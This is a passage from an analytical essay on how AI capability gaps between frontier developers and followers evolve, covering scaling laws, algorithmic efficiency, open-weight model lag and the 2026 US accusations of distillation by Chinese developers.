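| March 2026 | 47% | 18% | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| March 2028 | 87% | 41% | 38 hours | 2.6 hours |
| March 2031 | 99% | 79% | 1,300 hours | 18 hours |
| March 2033 | 99.9% | 92% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The gap in success rates peaks at about 47 percentage points in early 2028 and falls to 8 by 2033. Over the same five years, the gap in time horizons grows from 35 hours to about 14,000, or seven years of full-time work. An analyst looking at the success rates would conclude that many developers can soon do what the leader does, while one looking at the time horizons would conclude from the same trend that frontier capability is becoming more concentrated.

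The dates are only illustrative, and they assume a trend that is already too slow. *METR Time Horizons* reports a later estimate in which horizons double about every three and a half months. At that pace, the success rates would converge sooner and the gap between the time horizons would grow faster.

The success rates give a different picture when restated as failure rates. In March 2028 the follower fails nearly five times as often as the leader, and in March 2033 about 90 times as often. This may not matter to a company that checks every result, but it will matter a great deal to one that wants to leave an agent unsupervised for a year, carrying out thousands of tasks. Fogelson and colleagues point out that reliability counted in "nines" (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no ceiling and rises with the logarithm of compute, so the leader's advantage in reliability does not fade.

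People often infer diminishing returns to scale from measures that would show them in any case. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fitted a curve with a ceiling near 95% to MMLU-Pro scores and found that a tenfold increase in compute would eventually add less than one point. Any curve with a ceiling eventually flattens. By Shukla's figures, raising the score from 90% to 95% takes 5.6 times the compute and halves the number of mistakes.

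Matching past frontier scores is getting easier, but reaching the current frontier depends increasingly on compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found that the minimum compute needed for a given benchmark score has fallen rapidly, while the share of frontier performance that scaling explains rose from 77% to 88%.

The right measure depends on what people want from a model. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* compares language models to passenger aircraft. Supersonic flight halved the time to cross the Atlantic, but this wasn't worth the cost and the noise. If further improvement is similarly not worth its cost for most uses of AI, slower scaling would leave many developers with products that are good enough, and leaders would find it hard to charge more. Some dangers also level off as models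 improve. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through a phishing campaign, further improvement may add little to the harm, and every developer that reaches that level adds to the risk.

For work where longer tasks are always worth more, slower scaling would stop the leader's relative advantage from growing but would not remove it. In Fogelson and colleagues' figures, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about three times as long. If spending levelled off with one developer at a tenth of the leader's compute, the leader could still handle tasks about three times as long. The smaller developer could stay in business, but the most ambitious projects would go to the few developers with the most compute.

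### When the opponent improves too

Chess programs converged long ago in their ability to beat people, but not in their ability to beat each other. A cheap smartphone can beat any grandmaster, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a supercomputer. In the Bradley–Terry system, which many rankings use, a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. If a person has a strength of 1 and two programs have strengths of 1,000 and 100,000, then in a game without draws the programs beat the person 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, which is practically the same. But the stronger program beats the weaker one 99% of the time.

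Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge an objection to their argument that diminishing returns let smaller developers catch up. In a contest, each side looks for situations that the other handles badly, so a difference too small to show up in average loss may decide the result. Financial trading and computer security both work this way. The better model's advantage could still fade as programs approach perfect play, but nobody knows how close to perfect a program can get at trading or hacking.

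Some rewards go to whoever is ahead, however small the lead. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract for the model that does best on a test. Their theorems do not cover such cases, because the reward depends on several developers' performance and can jump when one overtakes another. If the test is exact, the leader wins the contract even when all the models perform almost equally well. If the result is partly luck, a tiny lead only slightly improves the odds of winning. A slowdown would therefore support more developers when results are partly luck than when tests are exact.

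Lower-ranked models have gained considerably on the leader. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 50th-ranked model shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The scores have no upper limit, so models reaching a maximum score can't explain the narrowing.

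Raman and colleagues also found that developers improve most where they are weakest. When a developer trailed the best rival by an extra ten points in one category, such as mathematics or creative writing, its next release typically gained about five extra points there. They theorize that gaps close if returns diminish and trailing developers still have enough room to improve, but do not expect competition to guarantee this. The gaps narrowed while leaders were still raising their spending, so this convergence did not depend on a slowdown.

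Customers have also spread out among developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. The effective number is how many equally large developers would produce the same concentration of use. However, 70% of use still went to models near the top, within 150 points of the Arena leader.

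Votes on everyday questions probably make the models look more alike than they are. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), eight models from different organisations differed by at most 2.9 percentage points in perceived fidelity, but automated tests still showed differences between them. Models' scores were also further apart on the harder version of the Artificial Analysis index.

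### Skills that human text does not contain

Gundlach and colleagues attribute convergence to models learning to predict a fixed body of human writing. Larger models learn increasingly rare skills from it, until few are left to learn. Reinforcement learning (RL) weakens this explanation because it can teach a model skills that nobody has written down. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their argument holds for models trained with RL.

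Reinforcement learning can raise capability a great deal without lowering pretraining loss, so a follower could match the leader's loss and still be well behind in capability.

RL also helps more with some tasks than with others. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* around the time developers began using more RL and longer reasoning. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that RL training had not focused on this kind of work. A follower may therefore be close behind on one skill and far behind on another, depending on which skills each developer chose to train.

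RL makes one assumption of the theorem about ceilings harder to accept, although it does not overturn the theorem. Fogelson and colleagues assume that two developers with the same effective compute perform equally well. But if the leader has better practice tasks, its scores might level off at 95% while the follower's level off at 80%, and extra compute would never close that gap. A slowdown in pretraining alone would then do little to increase the number of frontier developers, because the leaders could spend the money on RL instead, and followers would need good practice tasks as well as chips.

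### How long followers might have to wait

Even if the loss gap eventually closes, it may stay open for longer than anyone plans ahead. It takes about 9 years from the start to fall back to half its peak if α = 0.155, and 25 years if α = 0.057. For a developer that kept GPT-4's budget, those points would come in 2032 and 2048, respectively.

Researchers can't easily settle which value of α is right because they have to estimate it together with the floor L₀. Assuming a lower floor generally leads to a smaller estimate of α, which implies slower convergence. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss to limit development.

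Leaders can also jump ahead in ways that a smooth curve doesn't show. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress in early 2026 may be an example. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) says the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration was a one-off and does not contradict diminishing returns in the long run. But it does show that a leader that seems to have stalled can pull away again within months, leaving followers that caught up during the pause little time to benefit.

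Slower growth in compute can delay convergence. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the division into meek and mighty measures stays the same if everyone's effective compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, but the follower then takes longer to approach the ceiling. This is the less helpful kind of slowdown for small developers, because the hardware and algorithmic gains they rely on slow along with the leader's spending.

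A slowdown that affects only spending would be better for smaller developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the next generation of training runs could cost $1 billion to $10 billion each, and companies may cut spending sharply if earlier investments fail to bring in revenue. Further gains in capability would then depend more on better algorithms, and the follower that Gundlach and colleagues describe keeps up only if it gets those algorithms as soon as the leader does.

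## How algorithmic progress changes who can reach the frontier

A better training method helps both the developers trying to reach the frontier and those already there. Pilz, Heim and Brown named these two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more organisations can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that every organisation, including the one that spends the most, gets a better model for the same money. They expected the largest spenders to keep reaching new capabilities first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

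### Sixfold gains a year

The access effect can be very fast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. Here is what that rate would do to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| When | Training compute needed | H100 chips for a 72-day run | Cost at GPT-4's price per operation |
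| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | 40,000 | $200 million |
| In one year | 1.7×10^25 FLOP | 6,700 | $33 million |
| In two years | 2.8×10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | $6 million |
| In three years | 4.6×10^23 FLOP | 190 | $0.9 million |

The chip counts assume that each chip does as much useful work as in Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B. The costs exclude staff and experiments, and would fall further with cheaper hardware.

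Suppose a follower has a fixed budget of 10^25 FLOP. After about 15 months, algorithmic progress lets it reach the capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. But if the leader starts at 10^26 FLOP, benefits from the same algorithmic progress, and quadruples its compute every year, its effective compute grows nearly 60-fold over the same period. The follower reaches the old frontier, but the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 10 times to nearly 60 times.

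If the leader's spending has levelled off, faster algorithmic progress shortens the follower's delay. The lags in the previous section are based on 2.8-fold yearly gains from algorithms. With sixfold gains, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 13 months behind instead of 20. A developer would need about a third of the leader's compute, instead of half, to stay within 180 days of the leader.

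This works only if the follower gets each improvement as soon as the leader does. If it has to wait d years, its lag in years becomes

lag = [ln R + d·ln g_a] / ln(g_a·g_h)

where R is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g_a and g_h are again the yearly gains from algorithms and hardware. With g_a = 6 and g_h = 1.4, a follower with exactly as much compute as the leader is 10 months behind if it learns of everything a year late. To make up for that delay with chips alone, it would need six times the leader's compute.

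### How much progress developers share

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure what developers share and what they keep to themselves in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + δ_t + ν_j + ε

y is a model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. β is the effect of compute. At the estimated value of 0.79, ten times the compute raises a model's score from 50% to 69%. δ_t is the same for all models released in one period, so it captures shared progress. ν_j, the "secret sauce", is the same for all models from one developer. ε is the remaining variation specific to each model.

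Matching the models of late 2024 and early 2025 with the shared methods of about 20 months earlier would have taken about 7.5 times the compute. This figure comes from dividing the shared effect for the last period, 0.69, by 0.79 and raising ten to that power. It implies a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year, slower than the sixfold estimate. All of the gain had arrived by the middle period, which ended in June 2024, although the margins of error allow for some progress afterwards. Developers may have started to keep more of their improvements secret. The equation gives each developer one fixed effect across all periods, so a new secret improvement would appear as a model effect.

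Training compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all the models and 45% among models from major developers. Model effects explain 47% and 36%, respectively. Developer effects and shared progress together explain the remaining fifth or so in both cases. Shared progress may still be important, but it explains little of the difference between models because it helps all of them.

The estimated differences in efficiency between developers are large but imprecise. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Their estimate for OpenAI is about 10 times, but a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to more than 500 times, so the data can't show whether OpenAI had any secret advantage. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release date, a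 model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Compute mattered most at the frontier, and better methods mattered most for small models:

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
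| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effects | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effects | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best score rose from 30% to 85%, and the extra compute accounts for more than the whole increase. In the other comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B scored slightly higher than Google's Flan-UL2 with a fiftieth of the compute. The +0.8 for developer effects there reflects the difference between Nvidia and Google, not progress by either.

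The frontier result probably overstates the role of compute. It rests on a 5,000-fold increase in training compute, from 8×10^23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B to an estimated 4×10^27 for GPT-4.5. Llama 2 is a low starting point, because GPT-4 came out earlier and used about 25 times as much. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the outside estimate is almost certainly too high. Even if the largest runs had grown fourfold a year since GPT-4, they would reach only 3×10^27 FLOP by late 2026, well after GPT-4.5's release in February 2025. An inflated estimate would also explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient in the table. If its true compute was a tenth of the estimate, compute contributed +2.1 and the model effect was only −0.5.

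Compute would still be the largest contributor, even when Mertens and colleagues dropped all the models whose compute figures came from that outside source. But they left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Adding ten of them made frontier progress depend less on scale.

More recent guesses give algorithms a bigger role. *My picture of the present in AI* says they probably provide most AI progress, perhaps 60% or 80%. Similarly, if algorithms improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fourfold, algorithms supply 56% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. When training compute grows 5,000-fold in two years, almost any improvement in algorithms is small by comparison.

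### Algorithms that work better at scale

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm helps every developer by the same factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important improvements of the past decade probably did more for larger training runs. They describe an improvement with a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the performance the old one reached with C. An algorithm is scale-invariant if f is a constant, such as 2, and scale-dependent if f grows with C.

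This happens whenever a new method has a steeper scaling law. Suppose the removable loss is A·C^(−a) with the old method and B·C^(−b) with the new one, and b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a is 0.8 times b, for example, each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage 1.6 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with either the Transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, or the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Changes made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affected the slope of its scaling law. Most of the changes they tested one at a time saved less than half the compute, and combining improvements saved less than the product of their separate gains.

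They identified one other scale-dependent improvement, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more data. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending relatively little of any extra compute on data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. The earlier advice did little harm in small runs but wasted more compute as runs grew.

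Gundlach and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that, for a training run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023, algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The two scale-dependent improvements accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over a decade. An academic team with a small budget may therefore have gained more from cheaper chips than from better algorithms.

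The large figure is uncertain because it comes from extending curves far beyond the largest models tested, which had 29 million parameters. A small error in a curve's slope becomes a large error in the figure at that distance. The study also covers innovations only through 2023 and excludes reinforcement learning.

Algorithms that work better at larger scale hurt smaller followers more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25. If the gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it is 3.1-fold at 10^24 FLOP. A company with a tenth of the compute of a leader at 10^25 FLOP therefore gets most of the benefit, while a university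 with a hundred-thousandth gets almost none.

Small developers also have trouble finding algorithms that help only at large scale. A method that improves a model trained with 10^25 FLOP may do nothing in a small test, or even make the model worse, so a developer that can afford only small tests may discard it. A leader can help followers a great deal just by publishing that a method works at scale. Otherwise, they may have to pay for large experiments to find out.

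If training runs stop growing, scale-dependent algorithms also stop becoming more valuable, which would slow the gains that followers rely on. Davidson thinks the effect is small when companies measure efficiency from one year to the next. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3×10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. Suppose the company also tries the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP and finds that the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5×10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain at constant compute is then 2.5-fold, which is what a follower that couldn't afford a larger run would get. These numbers are also invented, and Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real ones.

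### The loss curves

Until late 2026, outsiders knew very little about how quickly the leaders' pretraining was improving. OpenAI then published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan responded twelve days later with Anthropic's record. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, that record begins with the first Claude in 2023, and the unreleased model from November has a much lower loss than its predecessors. Each curve shows how fast one company's pretraining has improved, but the two companies' losses aren't comparable because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens.

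In Cotra and Denain's analysis for METR, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before. Under the scaling law, a small fall in loss is proportional to the removable loss, which shrinks as loss falls, times the growth in the logarithm of effective compute. This roughly implies that the logarithm is growing at least seven times as fast as before. If OpenAI's effective compute is now growing 24-fold a year, from sixfold better algorithms and fourfold larger runs, it was growing at most about 1.6-fold a year before.

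That earlier figure is remarkably low for a leading developer, which fits the explanation that OpenAI had neglected pretraining and then caught up. As support, gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thinks METR should have included this explanation in its analysis. Some of the break could also come from the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress made around 2024, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

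Loss curves also omit any gains from better reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as using ten times the pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models need much more compute for each answer.

That improvement may have taken about a year to spread from one leading developer to another. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's capability index in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, but Anthropic got it later. If so, even a rich and expert rival took a year to benefit from a method whose results everyone could see. Many observers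 instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI systems helping with the research.

### Cheap training or secret methods

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them considerably less. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that compute is a poorer guide to frontier progress than outsiders had assumed. He said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

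This may mean that the frontier is much cheaper to reach than people believed. A run of 10^26 FLOP occupies about 40,000 H100s for 72 days. The computing power that Epoch AI estimates was in operation at the end of 2025 would be enough for 300 to 400 such runs at once. Many large companies and most rich governments could pay $200 million for one. If so, there are few frontier developers mainly because few organisations have tried seriously, and the number could rise quickly.

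There are good reasons not to go that far. "Most" allows for exceptions, which may include the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then cut the compute needed to a third. If so, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. The compute figure for a single training run also leaves out the failed experiments that led to it. If a developer trains a smaller model partly on a larger model's outputs, the smaller model's figure excludes the compute used for the larger one.

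The stronger objection is that several developers have far more computing power than this and still aren't at the frontier. At the end of 2025, xAI had enough chips for about 16 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, and Meta's AI laboratory had enough for more than 25. A year later, neither was within five points of the leader on the Intelligence Index. If the methods behind Claude were common knowledge, both companies could have used them many times over. They must have lacked something other than chips, and unpublished methods are an obvious candidate, along with good training data and experienced staff.

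Anthropic favours this second reading. According to IT之家, the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, although it acknowledges that it can't see their data. Anthropic has commercial reasons to say so, but McCandlish admitted that publishing the compute figures would weaken its competitive position somewhat, which is why developers usually keep such figures secret.

Secret training methods lose their value quickly. If followers make their training six times as efficient each year by other means, a secret that makes training three times as efficient gives the leader an advantage of about seven months, and one that makes it ten times as efficient gives about 15 months. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep finding new ones. The best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the best public closed model in early December, which is hard to explain if secret methods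 alone decide who reaches the frontier.

Both readings are probably partly right. Training a frontier model takes less compute than outsiders thought, so cost keeps out fewer organisations than earlier forecasts implied. Knowing how to train one has become a larger part of the barrier. xAI and Meta show that a developer can have plenty of chips and still lack that knowledge. Moonshot's short lag suggests that followers can acquire it within months or find a way around it, such as learning from the leaders' models.

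## How followers catch up through open weights and distillation

A developer that can't match the leader's budget can avoid paying to repeat research the leader has already done. It can build on published weights, train on a stronger model's outputs, hire the leader's researchers or read their papers.

### What each route copies

Published weights help a follower most, because it gets a finished model without paying for the training run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full recipe for the data. A company can adapt such a model to its own needs, but it can't repeat the training or learn from the weights how to build a better successor. The three current leaders also keep their best models closed, so a follower that starts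 from open weights is already some months behind.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher" model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes an early example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B. The student learns the skills that the teacher's outputs demonstrate but little about subjects they don't cover, and its developer doesn't get the teacher's weights or training methods.

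Narrow skills survive distillation better than broad ones. A 32-billion-parameter student distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 94% on a maths benchmark, compared with R1's 97%, but only 62% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 84% in maths and 34% in science. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) draws on these and similar results to estimate that distillation lets a developer get close to frontier capability with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. The developer probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

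Hiring from leading developers brings followers experience, including knowledge of which experiments failed, but recruits leave their old employer's chips, data and code behind. Followers also struggle to attract these recruits. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are around twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Followers learn from papers and product launches that something can be done, and often roughly how. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. These followers still had to work out the missing details and pay for their own training runs. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs,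 so copying has not removed their need to do research. Leaders also read followers' papers, so open publication does not necessarily narrow the gap.

The formula for a follower's lag puts a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute 13 months behind, if algorithms bring sixfold gains each year and the leader's spending has levelled off. If distillation makes the follower's training five times as efficient, it is as if the follower had half the leader's compute, and the lag falls to four months. The formula stops working if distillation saves more than tenfold, because the follower would then be ahead of the model it is copying. A follower also can't copy a model before it is available, and its own training takes time.

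### How far behind the open models are

The best open-weight models are between two and ten months behind the best closed ones, depending on how one measures.

Raschka measured how far open models lag behind closed ones using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on a common scale. An open model's lag is the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as well and the release of the open model's weights. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Epoch AI instead averages the lag on its own capability index over several months. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

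*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open model doing the same. Eight of the benchmarks are private, so developers can't see the questions.

Other estimates cover particular skills. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares open and closed models on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes results from a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

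| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress Index | 64 days at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release, 93 days a month later | Raschka |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average since January 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models* |
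| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| Long cyber exercises | 7 months | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The most important difference is that open models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones. Their developers may have trained on public test questions, or very similar ones, which would raise their scores without improving the models as much at other tasks. Part of the difference may also come from the testing, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup there can lower the score. Even so, the private benchmarks are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work, which would put open models more than half a year behind.

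The measured gap also depends on the date, because a single release can change it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, puts the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, at DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The clock method puts the smallest gap around DeepSeek-R1, which came out the next month and passed several scores that o1-preview had reached 130 days earlier.

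The sources don't agree on the trend either. The gap has grown since R1 by the clock method, and Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber skills. Ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled American leaders on key benchmarks, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) treats this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. Amodei's claim can be checked against AISI's cyber results and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, but not against general benchmarks. Those two estimates fall around the bottom of his range.

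The difference in capability between closed and open models can grow even if the lag between them stays constant. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length doubled every 3.5 months, as METR now estimates, the same lag would mean tasks 2.4 times as long.

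### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts and platforms, and that the agencies inferred from the scale that distillation was critical to China's industrial policy for AI. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to taking restricted capabilities to build rival models.

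China's foreign ministry called the US accusations unfounded (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models.

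Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. The review doesn't show how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap, and sources disagree. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" in Just Security.

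The amounts of text involved are too small for the most extreme version of the American claim to be true. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is less than 1% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. The Chinese developers must therefore have done their own pretraining. But a few billion well-chosen tokens can greatly improve the later stages of training, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1.

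Comparing two models gives an estimate of how much is left for distillation to explain. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a score of 148 and training compute of 5.8×10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-5, released 173 days earlier, has a score of 150 and a speculative compute estimate of 6.6×10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. Sixfold yearly progress in algorithms would account for a factor of 2.3 over that time, leaving a factor of nearly five. Epoch AI thinks distillation can save about that much compute, so it could be the largest single factor, as Washington believes, without being the only one. Unusually good engineering, training aimed at benchmarks, or an overestimate of GPT-5's compute could also explain the remainder.

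### When trailing developers catch up

Raman and colleagues worked out conditions under which every trailing developer eventually catches up. In their model, developers invest in several skills at once to win more head-to-head comparisons. Two conditions together are enough to close all the gaps. The first is that extra investment eventually adds almost nothing to anyone's skills. The second is that developers improve enough where they trail:

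Σ g·Δθ ≥ β·Σ g²

Here g is a developer's gap to the leader in one skill, Δθ is its improvement in that skill over one period, and β is a constant above zero. The sums run over all developers and skills. The inequality holds with β = 0.2, for example, if every developer improves by at least 20% of each gap in every period. This doesn't guarantee that followers catch up, because the leader is improving too. If the leader gains 10 points per period and a follower gains 20% of its gap, the gap settles at 50 points. It disappears only if the leader's gains fade, as they do when returns diminish.

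Raman and colleagues also give conditions that guarantee such catching up, with

β = pμ / (M + pμ)

μ measures how much a trailing developer can still improve relative to its gap, p is the minimum competitive value of an improvement, and M limits how quickly extra investment gets more expensive. Copying is not part of the model, but it would plausibly raise μ, since a developer with a better model to learn from can improve cheaply.

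The narrowing found on LM Arena extends almost to the top of the ranking. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage shrank by 53% over the 10th-ranked model, by 61% over the 20th, and by somewhat more over the 50th. The number of developers within 200 points of the leader rose only 1.4-fold, much less than the number within 100 points, which suggests that many of those now near the top were already fairly close. Ten of the 12 developers with enough releases to study tended to improve most where they trailed, and this tendency was strongest among weaker models.

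One would expect this if followers were copying, but also if they were solving easier problems on their own. Developers' models also still differ from one another. Cohere's, for instance, stayed relatively strong in creative writing throughout.

### What could stop the copying

A leader can keep its best models internal. Followers can't distil a model they can't query, and if a leader holds back each model for six months, a follower three months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the leader's internal one. But the leader gives up revenue, and customers may go to a rival that does release its best model. Followers can also switch to distilling another developer's model: the agencies named models from four American developers. Withholding therefore works well only if all the leaders do it. Even then, some of the internal model's skill will become available to followers if the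 leader uses it to train the models it sells.

Leaders can also sell access only to approved customers, or block accounts that seem to be collecting training data. These measures are more likely to stop campaigns of millions of requests than a project like the one in Shanghai, which used 5,000 answers. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Existing models won't get worse when their developers lose access to a teacher, but their successors may improve more slowly. Leaders also have feedback from their users, which followers can't get by querying a model, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on it.

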